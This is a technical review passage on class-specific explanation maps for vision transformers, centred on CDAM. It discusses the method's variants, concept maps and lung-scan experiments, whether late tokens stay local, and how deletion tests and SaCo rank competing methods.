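Because of this factor, CDAM inherits both the sharp outlines and the defects of a model's attention. Brocki and colleagues note that backbones with good attention maps also give good CDAMs. Their main backbone is DINO, but they also show maps from SWAG, a model trained on photographs with hashtags as labels. SWAG's maps are coarser because it uses 16 × 16 patches.

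### Smooth and Integrated CDAM

A gradient is only accurate near the point where it is calculated, so small changes to the tokens could change the map. Smooth CDAM adds random noise to the tokens 50 times, calculates a map each time and averages the maps. Brocki and colleagues chose the amount of noise using 200 validation images.

Integrated CDAM moves the tokens from all zeros to their actual values in 50 steps, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the tokens. Integrated Gradients, the method it adapts, guarantees that the scores of all inputs add up to the output at the end of the path minus the output at the start. In the small example, the "dog" score is 1.7 at the end and 0 at the start. Integrated CDAM gives 1.89 to the dog patch, −0.43 to the cat patch and 0.24 to [CLS], which gets a score because its query affects the attention weights. These add up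 to 1.7, while the plain CDAM scores add up to 3.15. The heat map leaves out the [CLS] score, so the scores it shows need not add up to the class score.

Both variants change tokens instead of pixels, so the image passes through the earlier blocks only once. In a model with 12 blocks, 50 passes through the last block take about as much compute as four passes through the whole network, plus the backward passes. Brocki and colleagues recommend trying plain CDAM first and using the smooth version when faithfulness matters most. The smooth version scored best on their masking test with several objects.

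### Maps for a concept without a classifier

CDAM can also explain a concept that no classifier has learned. The user collects example images, and the average of their final [CLS] vectors becomes the concept vector l_c. The similarity between l_c and the final [CLS] vector l of a new image then replaces the class score:

S(i,c) = Σ_j T_ij ∂(l·l_c)/∂T_ij

Brocki and colleagues use the dot product but mention cosine similarity and distance as alternatives. If a few cat photographs have the average vector (0.5, 2), the dog patch in the two-patch image gets −0.76 and the cat patch gets 2.12. The calculation is the same as for a linear classifier with the weights (0.5, 2), but these weights have not been trained to separate cats from anything else. If all photographs share some features in this space, those features also raise the similarity.

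For most of their examples, Brocki and colleagues averaged 30 images from one ImageNet class. The user chooses the images, and the model determines which shared features make up the concept. In a photograph of tools, the concept from hammer images highlighted mainly the hammer, but also the wooden handles of screwdrivers and a metal socket on a ratchet. They infer that the concept includes wooden handles and metal heads.

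Concepts can also be narrower than any class. With ten images of stripes from outside ImageNet, the map highlighted a zebra's body but not a cheetah's. With ten images of animal tails, it highlighted mainly the cheetah's tail, although many of the images also showed hindquarters and legs.

In another photograph, the concept defined by 30 images of African elephants highlighted most of an elephant's body but gave parts of the trunk negative scores. The zebra concept gave parts of the trunk positive scores. Brocki and colleagues suggest that the model mistakes the wrinkles for stripes. This is plausible, but they did not test whether smoothing out the wrinkles in the photograph lowers the similarity to the zebra vector, and their evidence for the concept maps consists of pictures.

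### The lung scans

The medical application uses the Lung Image Database Consortium collection, which contains 1,018 records of lung CT scans. Up to four annotators marked the nodules in each scan. Preprocessing left 854 cropped nodules, 443 labeled benign and 411 labeled malignant. Brocki and colleagues fine-tuned a DINO backbone on most of them and kept 15%, about 128 crops, for testing.

The best test accuracy was 0.85, with a standard error of about three percentage points because there were so few test images. The researchers reached this figure by searching over the number of trainable layers and the dropout rate, which is the share of units switched off at random during training. If they chose the model by its test result, 0.85 is somewhat optimistic. Models based on DeiT and DINOv2 reached 0.896 and 0.904, but those figures are averages over five validation folds, so they are not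 directly comparable with 0.85.

Positive scores mark areas that push this model towards "malignant", and negative scores mark areas that push it towards "benign". Raw attention covered the nodule for both labels, while CDAM divided it into areas with positive and negative scores.

A second model predicted eight properties that doctors use to describe nodules: subtlety, calcification, sphericity, margin, lobulation, spiculation, texture and diameter. Its maps differed between properties for the same nodule:

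| Property | Positive scores | Other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | edge of the nodule | negative in the body of the nodule |
| Diameter | body of the nodule | near zero or slightly negative in the background |
| Sphericity | curved parts of the outline | |
| Spiculation | needle-like spikes, in most cases | low inside the nodule |

These patterns fit the meaning of the terms, and spiculation is often a sign of malignancy. But Brocki and colleagues judged the maps by eye. They report no assessment by clinicians and no numerical comparison with a ground truth. They also leave to future work the study of how people use such explanations.

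The collection includes outlines of the nodules, which could show whether the scores fall on the nodule, but not whether the model uses the right part of it, since they don't mark which areas indicate cancer. One could erase the spikes from a scan and check whether the predicted spiculation falls. Until someone does this, the lung maps show that CDAM can produce different maps for different questions about the same small region, but not that those maps are correct.

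### Whether a late token still stands for its patch

Brocki and colleagues acknowledge CDAM's main limitation, which is that it explains only the classifier and the last block. The heat map still places each score over a patch of the original image. This is justified only if the token at that position still represents the patch after the earlier blocks have mixed information between positions. Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout because they doubted that tokens continue to represent their original patches.

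Suppose the earlier layers have changed the token at the dog position so that its value vector is 40% dog and 60% cat. The vector is then 0.4 × (4, −1) + 0.6 × (−1, 3) = (1, 1.4). With an attention weight of 0.5, the value part of CDAM gives the dog patch a score of +0.7 for "cat". This is the sum of −0.2 from the dog's own content and +0.9 from the cat patch. The map would therefore show the dog as evidence for "cat", even though the dog's own content lowers the "cat" score.

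Combining CDAM with rollout over the earlier layers would not fully solve this. Rollout would split the 0.7 40 to 60, giving the dog patch +0.28. It can trace how much of a token came from each patch, but it can't show that the two parts have opposite effects on the class.

The standard reply is that late tokens still hold much of the information from their own patch. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) supports this. The study compared each token in the final block with every input patch using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same images. Interior tokens were most similar to their own patch, while border tokens also resembled other border patches. The study attributes much of this locality to residual connections, which dominate the patch tokens in the second half of the network. Models that average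 their patch tokens instead of using [CLS] showed much less locality.

Two further studies support this. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) reconstructed images from a model's internal tokens after altering some of them. In a vision transformer, the damage stayed within the patches of the altered tokens. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) looked for the patches that activate individual features. In the fifth layer of a Base model, a feature for gravel responded to the stones in a photograph but not to the lizard sitting on them. The study found such spatial patterns in every layer except the last, where a feature for shopping carts was active almost uniformly across the image.

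To test this last-layer mixing, Ghiasi and colleagues applied the classifier trained on [CLS] to single patch tokens from the model's output. It classified 75.75% of images correctly on average, compared with 84.20% for [CLS]. When they kept [CLS] apart from the patches until the last block, accuracy was still 78.61%. Both results support CDAM, which uses the tokens just before this mixing and explains the block where [CLS] can collect most of the information needed for classification.

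But a token can resemble its own patch more than any other and still contain a lot from elsewhere. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* trained linear classifiers on single output tokens to predict either the token's position or the ImageNet class of the photograph. The table gives their accuracy for ordinary patch tokens, without the unusually long ones, and for [CLS]:

| Model | Position, patch token | Class, patch token | Class, [CLS] |
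|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small | 28.1% | 55.6% | 74.8% |
| DINOv2 Giant | 45.5% | 50.0% | 81.6% |
| DeiT-III Medium | 7.5% | 69.2% | 81.1% |
| OpenCLIP Base | 6.8% | 59.2% | 75.8% |

A random patch may show only sky or carpet, so its own content could hardly identify one of 1,000 classes half the time. These tokens must therefore contain information from other parts of the image. The study used tokens from one block later than CDAM does, after the mixing that Ghiasi and colleagues describe, so CDAM's tokens may be more local.

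The low position figures for DeiT-III and OpenCLIP seem to count more strongly against the reply, but position is an imperfect test because a token could lose its coordinates and still keep the colours and shapes of its patch. The study credits DINOv2's better results to training the model to predict the content of masked patches. The original DINO was not trained this way or included in these probes, so they don't show how local the tokens in Brocki and colleagues' main experiments are.

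*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether linear classifiers could recover a token's position from each layer of the image encoders in two models that answer questions about pictures. They could in the early layers, but largely could not by the final ones. In some models, then, the loss of position information may begin before the last block.

Training also affects locality. Siméoni and colleagues found that patch tokens became increasingly similar to the [CLS] token during DINOv3's long training. After 200,000 steps, the patches most similar to a chosen patch were mostly related to it, but by 600,000 steps they included many irrelevant ones. The tokens with unusually long vectors in large models are even less local, since Darcet and colleagues found that they hold little information about their own patch. If CDAM highlights such a token, the evidence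 may come from anywhere in the image.

The normalisation before attention may help to keep the two kinds of information separate. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, compared tokens before and after this step in DINOv2 and DeiT-III. The similarity between [CLS] and the patch tokens fell to around zero or below, and the effect was strongest in the first and last blocks. CDAM uses the tokens after this step. The low similarity shows that the patch tokens differ from [CLS], but it does not show that their content comes from their own patches.

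### What reaches the classifier without the last block's patches

Even if every late token represented its own patch perfectly, CDAM would miss the information already in [CLS] before the last attention layer. The residual connection carries that information around the layer, so the map assigns it to no patch. If that information contributed 1.5 of a class score of 1.7, the patches in the last block would account for only 0.2. The map could still look bright, because Brocki and colleagues scale each heat map separately.

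Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, measured how often this matters in DINOv2. They let [CLS] attend to only the patches or only the registers in the last layer and compared each result with the normal output. In the Small and Base models, the patches alone reproduced the output almost perfectly. In the Large and Giant models they did not, and a classifier trained on the normal output did poorly when it received only the patches' contribution. For one photograph in the Giant model, the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full output of the attention step, so the two were practically unrelated.

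Removing the registers did not help the Giant model. Without them, [CLS]'s own residual connection contributed much more than the patches did, and [CLS] was already close to its final state one layer earlier, whereas in the smaller models it changed sharply in the last layer. Lappe and Giese therefore warn against using last-layer attention in very large models to judge where the output came from. The warning applies equally to CDAM, which can redistribute the last layer's attention between classes but cannot recover what earlier layers already passed to [CLS].

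Brocki and colleagues used backbones with 21 to 86 million parameters, about the size of the DINOv2 models in which the last layer's patches accounted for the output. Explaining only the last block seems a reasonable shortcut at this size, but for a model with a billion parameters, one would first have to check how much the class score still depends on the patches in that block.

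## Testing whether a map follows the class and the model

In a photograph with a single object, a class-agnostic map can pass the deletion test just by covering that object. Brocki and colleagues therefore used photographs with two labelled objects. They masked pixels in the order given by the map for one class, then in the order given by the map for the other, and measured the first class's score both times. If a method follows the class, the second order should do much worse.

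### Explaining the wrong class on purpose

The test set consisted of 1,000 ImageNet validation images with more than one label. Brocki and colleagues removed images whose labels named the same object, such as "notebook" and "laptop". The model was a linear classifier on a frozen DINO backbone, and blurred pixels replaced the originals. Fidelity is the area between the least-important-first and most-important-first curves of the class score, so a random order gets about 0. The measure of class discrimination is

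fidelity with the right map − fidelity with the wrong map

In the two-patch image, the map of contributions to "dog" ranks the dog patch first and has an average gap of 0.77 for the "dog" score. The map for "cat" ranks the cat patch first. This reverses the masking order, so the gap becomes −0.77 and the two gaps differ by 1.53. Raw attention ranks the dog patch first for both classes, so its difference is 0.

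The last column of the table gives the fidelity on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images. The wrong map's fidelity is the right map's fidelity minus the difference.

| Method | Right map | Wrong map | Difference | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 4 | 823 | 890 |
| CDAM | 632 | −107 | 739 | 623 |
| Integrated CDAM | 669 | −39 | 708 | 753 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | −38 | 681 | 733 |
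| Integrated gradients | 574 | 34 | 540 | 644 |
| Input × gradient | 439 | 6 | 433 | 465 |
| TransMM | 643 | 350 | 293 | 957 |
| Partial LRP | 348 | 345 | 3 | 674 |
| Raw attention | 393 | 393 | 0 | 771 |

Ranking pixels by Smooth CDAM's map for the wrong class was about as useful as ordering them at random. Plain CDAM's map for the wrong class did worse than random. Brocki and colleagues attribute this to a partly reversed ranking, because pixels that support one class often count against the other.

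TransMM had the same fidelity as Grad-CAM with the right map, but its wrong map kept 54% of that fidelity. Clipping may be one reason. In the two-layer example, TransMM's "cat" map gave the dog patch a small positive value, which would rank it above a background patch with a value of zero. Masking by that map would remove the cat first, then the dog, then the background, so the "cat" map would partly work for "dog" too. A signed map can rank the dog last. The experiment did not isolate the effect of clipping, for example by testing TransMM without it.

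Integrated gradients and input × gradient lost almost all of their fidelity when tested with the wrong class's map. Yet Brocki and colleagues thought both methods' maps hardly changed with the class in a picture of a burger and a hotdog. The same pixels could stand out in the maps for both classes even if their scores change sign or order, so judging class sensitivity by eye can be misleading.

They did not test rollout. Its difference would be 0 by construction, but the test does not show how its ordinary fidelity would compare with that of raw attention.

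A second measure, box sensitivity, avoids ranking the pixels. Brocki and colleagues blurred 100 randomly placed squares in each image and correlated the change in the class score with the sum of the map's scores inside each square. They repeated this with squares of several sizes. The difference between maps for the right and wrong classes was 14.8 for Integrated CDAM, 14.6 for CDAM, 9.4 for Grad-CAM and 6.6 for TransMM. Raw attention's maps are identical for the two classes, so its difference of −0.2 probably comes from the random placement of the squares.

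### A different order on ordinary photographs

On the random images, TransMM had the highest fidelity, and plain CDAM scored below raw attention. CDAM's low score came from masking the most important pixels first, where its area of 801 was the worst of all the methods, compared with 475 for TransMM and 580 for raw attention (lower is better). When the least important pixels were masked first, CDAM's area of 1,423 was close to TransMM's 1,432 and above raw attention's 1,352 (higher is better).

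CDAM was thus good at identifying unimportant pixels but poor at identifying the most important ones. Averaging over noisy tokens reduced the second figure to 591, which suggests that noisy gradients had made some patches rank too high.

CDAM's maps also did well on compactness, the share of pixels that score no more than 5% of the map's maximum. The share was 88% for CDAM, 56% for raw attention and 48% for TransMM. It includes all negative scores, however large, so a map full of evidence against a class also counts as compact. Input × gradient also reached 88%, but its fidelity was much lower.

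### Comparing two maps without masking anything

To measure class sensitivity, Jo and colleagues produced two maps for each image, one for the predicted class and one for the class with the next highest score. They calculated the rank correlation ρ between the maps.

They print the score as 1 − ρ/2, which cannot fall below 0.5, yet all the scores they report are below 0.41. Rollout gives identical maps, so its ρ is 1 and the printed formula would give 0.5 instead of the reported 0.000. The formula that fits the results is

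class sensitivity = (1 − ρ)/2

The score is 0 if the maps rank the patches identically, 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated, and 1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. The table shows the scores for 800 ImageNet training images, four from each of 200 classes. The corrected formula gives the rank correlations.

| Method | Class sensitivity, ViT-Base | Rank correlation, ViT-Base | Class sensitivity, ViT-Large |
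|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.000 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| GMAR | 0.000 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.027 | 0.95 | 0.092 |
| Attention Guided CAM | 0.110 | 0.78 | 0.126 |
| LeGrad | 0.146 | 0.71 | 0.132 |
| Decision-Aware Attention Propagation | 0.259 | 0.48 | 0.355 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.262 | 0.48 | 0.355 |
| CDAM | 0.303 | 0.39 | 0.214 |

GMAR's scores are not exactly zero but round to it.

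A high score does not mean that the maps are right. A method that drew new random numbers for each class would get 0.5 on average, more than any method in the table.

A low score can also be misleading because most patches in a typical photograph show background. Suppose that 20 of 196 patches show a dog and 20 show a cat. The "dog" map ranks the dog patches first and the cat patches second, the "cat" map swaps the two groups, and both maps rank the 156 background patches identically. These maps are what a user would want, but their ρ is 0.987 and their class sensitivity is only 0.006. A method can score much higher by changing the order of the background patches between the two maps.

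The rival class may also be absent from the image. If the model predicts one breed of terrier and the rival is another, the evidence for both may lie in the same fur and ears, so accurate maps for the two classes could look much alike. The wrong-class test is more informative because both objects are in the picture and the model's score shows whether the map changed correctly.

### What deletion tests can miss

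The wrong-class test still relies on masking. A photograph with large parts missing is unlike the training images, so the class score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. The choice of fill also affects the result, as in the wafer study.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), several of whom also developed TokenTM, demonstrated the problem in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* with a photograph of a linnet, a small bird. They removed pixels in steps of 10%, in the order given by each of three maps: Transformer Attribution, raw attention and random numbers. With every map, ViT-Base's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels were gone and barely changed after that, so all three maps got high scores.

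On larger sets of images, random maps did about as well on the standard masking measures as several established methods, and sometimes better than Transformer Attribution and partial LRP. One likely reason is that the random maps gave each pixel its own score. Removing 10% of the pixels at random takes about 26 of the 256 pixels from every 16 × 16 patch, which damages the whole image. Masking with a patch-level map removes entire patches and leaves the others intact.

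The two masking orders also gave conflicting results. Integrated gradients did best on the three measures that remove the most important pixels first, but worst on the one that removes the least important first. Brocki and colleagues saw something similar on their two-object images, where integrated gradients had the best area for most-important-first masking but fell behind raw attention in the reverse order. They warn that masking artefacts can produce a good result when the most important pixels are removed first.

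Combining the two orders removes much of this problem. Ayyar and colleagues subtracted the most-important-first area from the least-important-first area on 5,000 ImageNet images. A random map scored 0.02, AttnLRP scored 8.69, and their class-agnostic RFEM scored 8.05. A map with a single bright spot in the centre of every image, where the object usually is, scored 1.26.

### SaCo: removing one group at a time

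Cumulative deletion has another weakness that combining the orders does not fix. It removes the lowest-ranked pixels only after everything else has gone, so it cannot show what they contribute to an otherwise complete image. It also uses only the order of the scores and ignores how far apart they are. Wu and colleagues address both points with the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, or SaCo:

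1. Sort the pixels by their score on the map and divide them into K groups of equal size, normally ten.
2. Add up the scores in each group.
3. Replace one group at a time with the image's mean value, leaving the rest intact, and record how much the probability of the predicted class falls.
4. For every pair of groups, take the difference between their total scores. Count it as positive if the higher-scoring group caused at least as large a fall, and as negative otherwise.
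5. Add up these signed differences and divide by the sum of their absolute values.

The result lies between −1 and 1, and random maps get 0 on average. Suppose three groups have total scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group has the highest score and the largest effect, so its score differences from the other two, 3 and 5, are added. The second has a higher score than the third but a smaller effect, so their difference, 2, is subtracted. SaCo is (3 + 5 − 2)/(3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6. If the totals had been 6, 2.1 and 1.9, the same mistake would have subtracted only 0.2, and SaCo would be 0.95.

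The table gives averages over ViT-Base, ViT-Large and DeiT-Base on ImageNet. ATTCAT is another attention-based method.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransMM | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| ATTCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Partial LRP | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Attention rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Raw attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
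| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

TransMM came first at every setting, but with 20 groups its lead over ATTCAT nearly disappeared. Rollout beat raw attention by a modest margin. Wu and colleagues also separated the effects of gradients and of combining layers, using ten groups:

| Layers | Attention alone | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.18 | 0.38 |
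| All layers | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Adding the gradient roughly doubled the last layer's score, while combining all layers without a gradient raised it by about a third. The class gradient therefore contributed more than rollout's matrix product. This agrees with Chefer and colleagues' finding that Transformer Attribution needs little beyond the last block.

SaCo checks which of two groups of pixels had the larger effect, but not how much larger. If a dog covers 30% of the image, removing one group of 10% may leave enough of the dog for the model to recognise, so important pixels can seem to have little influence. Squaring all the scores would keep their order but could change the coefficient. SaCo also uses only the predicted class, so it does not test class discrimination.

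On single images, SaCo's rankings correlated only weakly with those of existing measures (0.18 to 0.22), while the existing measures correlated at 0.48 with one another. Wu and colleagues conclude that SaCo measures something the others do not. The low correlation is consistent with that conclusion, but it does not show which measure better reflects the model's reasoning.

### Grad-CAM and gradient rollout on medical images

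Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared two existing methods, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, without proposing one of their own. They fine-tuned four models to recognise eight types of blood cell and to classify breast ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant. They then ran deletion tests (lower is better) and insertion tests (higher is better) on 520 cell images and 117 ultrasound images:

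| Images | Model | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, gradient rollout | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, gradient rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | ViT | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Blood cells | DeiT | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Blood cells | DINO | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Blood cells | Swin | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Ultrasound | ViT | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Ultrasound | DeiT | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
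| Ultrasound | DINO | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Ultrasound | Swin | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Grad-CAM did better than gradient rollout in 10 of Barekatain and Glocker's 16 comparisons, worse in five and the same in one. These results don't support their claim that Grad-CAM did better on every architecture. Gradient rollout had the lower deletion area for ViT and Swin on both kinds of image, though the Swin results are hard to interpret because rollout does not suit Swin's windowed attention.

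DINO with Grad-CAM had the best areas under the deletion and insertion curves on both datasets. This clearly favours Grad-CAM over gradient rollout for DINO. It is weaker evidence that DINO is easier to explain than the other models, because some models lose confidence faster than others when any part of an image is missing. Testing each model with a random order of deletion and insertion would have shown how much of DINO's advantage came from this. The models also differed in size, from "Tiny" to "Base", and in accuracy. DINO was the least accurate on the blood cells, at 96.97%, and well behind ViT and Swin on the ultrasound images.

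Barekatain and Glocker also examined mistakes. In one, DINO classified a monocyte as an immature granulocyte with 67% confidence, and the Grad-CAM map for that class was bright around the nucleus. They suggest that the nucleus's shape and granularity caused the error. The map supports the idea that the model relied on the nucleus, but it cannot show which property of the nucleus caused the error. One could test their explanation by altering the texture and the outline separately to see which change corrects the prediction.

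### Adding token scores to TransMM

*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026), a TU Wien thesis, tried to improve TransMM with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal vectors from a few active features, each ideally representing one recognisable concept. Šula trained autoencoders on the token vectors that pass between blocks. For each patch, he multiplied each feature's activity by the gradient of the class score with respect to that feature, then summed the products. The sum sets a gate that strengthens or weakens the patch in TransMM's attention maps before TransMM combines the layers.

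He tested the method on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and natural photographs. The models were a fine-tuned ViT-Base and CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions. The method raised SaCo by 10.5% to 34.8% over plain TransMM. It raised Faithfulness Correlation, which compares a map's scores with changes in the model's output, by 9.7% to 43.0%, and improved pixel flipping, a form of the deletion test, by 1.8% to 10.8%. All three gains were statistically significant on one dataset, and two of the three were significant on each of the others. No measure got worse on any dataset.

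It is less clear how much the concepts themselves contribute. The supplement to the workshop version, *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* (2026), shows that the sum over features reduces to

s = g · x̂

where g is the gradient at the token and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the token, without its bias term. This is input × gradient applied to a cleaned-up token, which makes it a close relative of the CDAM score. If the autoencoder reconstructs a token of (4, −1) as (3.8, −0.9) and the gradient is (0.5, 0), the score is 1.9 instead of 2.0. Using the original token would change the score only by g · e, where e is the reconstruction error. The autoencoder can therefore improve the score only by leaving out something unhelpful. The separate features may still help a person understand why a patch scored highly.

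Šula found that neither feature activations nor gradients were enough alone, which fits the formula. His measures do not compare maps for different classes, so the gains do not show whether the gate reduces the overlap that Brocki and colleagues found between TransMM's maps for the right and wrong classes.

### Filtering attention and comparing it with human gaze

Ayyar and colleagues also tested RFEM-Class, a class-specific version of RFEM that multiplies each attention matrix by its class gradient, then combines the layers separately for each head and filters the result as before. SAW, an earlier method, also weights attention by class gradients but averages the heads and does not filter. The table compares the class-specific methods on the photographs of Mexican buildings. The last column gives the largest change in the map relative to a small change in the image, so lower values mean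 a more stable map.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation with gaze | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFEM-Class | 0.282 | 0.878 | 0.489 | 3.6 |
| SAW | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.458 | 3.8 |
| AttnLRP | 0.315 | 0.552 | 0.417 | 6.1 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.325 | 0.867 | 0.447 | 13.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.414 | 0.820 | 0.388 | 6.2 |

RFEM-Class did best on all four measures, although its lead over SAW was small compared with the spread between images. The class-agnostic RFEM was even more stable, with an instability score of 1.8. Gradients seem to make these maps more sensitive to small changes in the image, but the instability measure doesn't account for whether the model's output also changed.

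How much class information helped depended strongly on the images. On ImageNet, adding it raised the combined score for the two masking orders only from 8.05 to 8.33. On 1,000 images from SALICON, a dataset of scenes that usually contain several objects, it raised the score from 0.075 to 0.30. RFEM did better on ImageNet than SAW and Transformer Attribution, which both use the class. Similarly, raw attention beat plain CDAM on Brocki and colleagues' random images.

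Ayyar and colleagues argue that agreement with human gaze should take precedence over other criteria because people read the maps. This is reasonable for a user who wants an intuitive picture. But gaze records show where people looked, not what the model used, so a high correlation makes a map plausible without making it faithful, in the terms of Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction.

### Why the rankings conflict

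Grad-CAM scored below raw attention on SaCo and had the worst deletion area on the Mexican buildings, but it was among the best methods in Brocki and colleagues' wrong-class test. Differences in implementation explain at least part of this disagreement. Wu and colleagues and Ayyar and colleagues followed Chefer and colleagues' version, which uses the last layer's attention as feature maps and so cannot reorder the patches within a head. Brocki and colleagues took the features from the last attention layer's output, which already includes the effect of the value vectors.

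The results for CDAM seem to conflict even more. Jo and colleagues found that CDAM had the highest class sensitivity on ViT-Base but also the worst deletion area, 0.484, compared with 0.397 for rollout. The gap was wider on ViT-Large, where CDAM scored 0.728 and rollout 0.564. Yet CDAM's insertion score on ViT-Base, 0.745, was close to the best score of 0.759.

Most of this is compatible with Brocki and colleagues' own figures for random images, where plain CDAM also had the worst area when the most important pixels were masked first. The photographs with two objects favour CDAM because its negative scores improve its results on them. Brocki and colleagues also used DINO, whose sharp attention maps CDAM inherits. Jo and colleagues used other pretrained backbones and did not include a smooth version of CDAM in their comparison. The larger gap on ViT-Large fits Lappe and Giese's finding that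 the last layer's patches explain less of the output in large DINOv2 models, but nobody has tested whether this is the cause.

Most of these comparisons also come from researchers testing their own explanation methods. Brocki and colleagues tuned Smooth CDAM's noise on validation images, though they did the same for the competing SmoothGrad. Ayyar and colleagues used the Mexican buildings dataset, where RFEM-Class had its clearest advantage, to study the effect of their filter's threshold. These choices don't invalidate the results, but a method may do less well on a model and dataset its developers did not choose.
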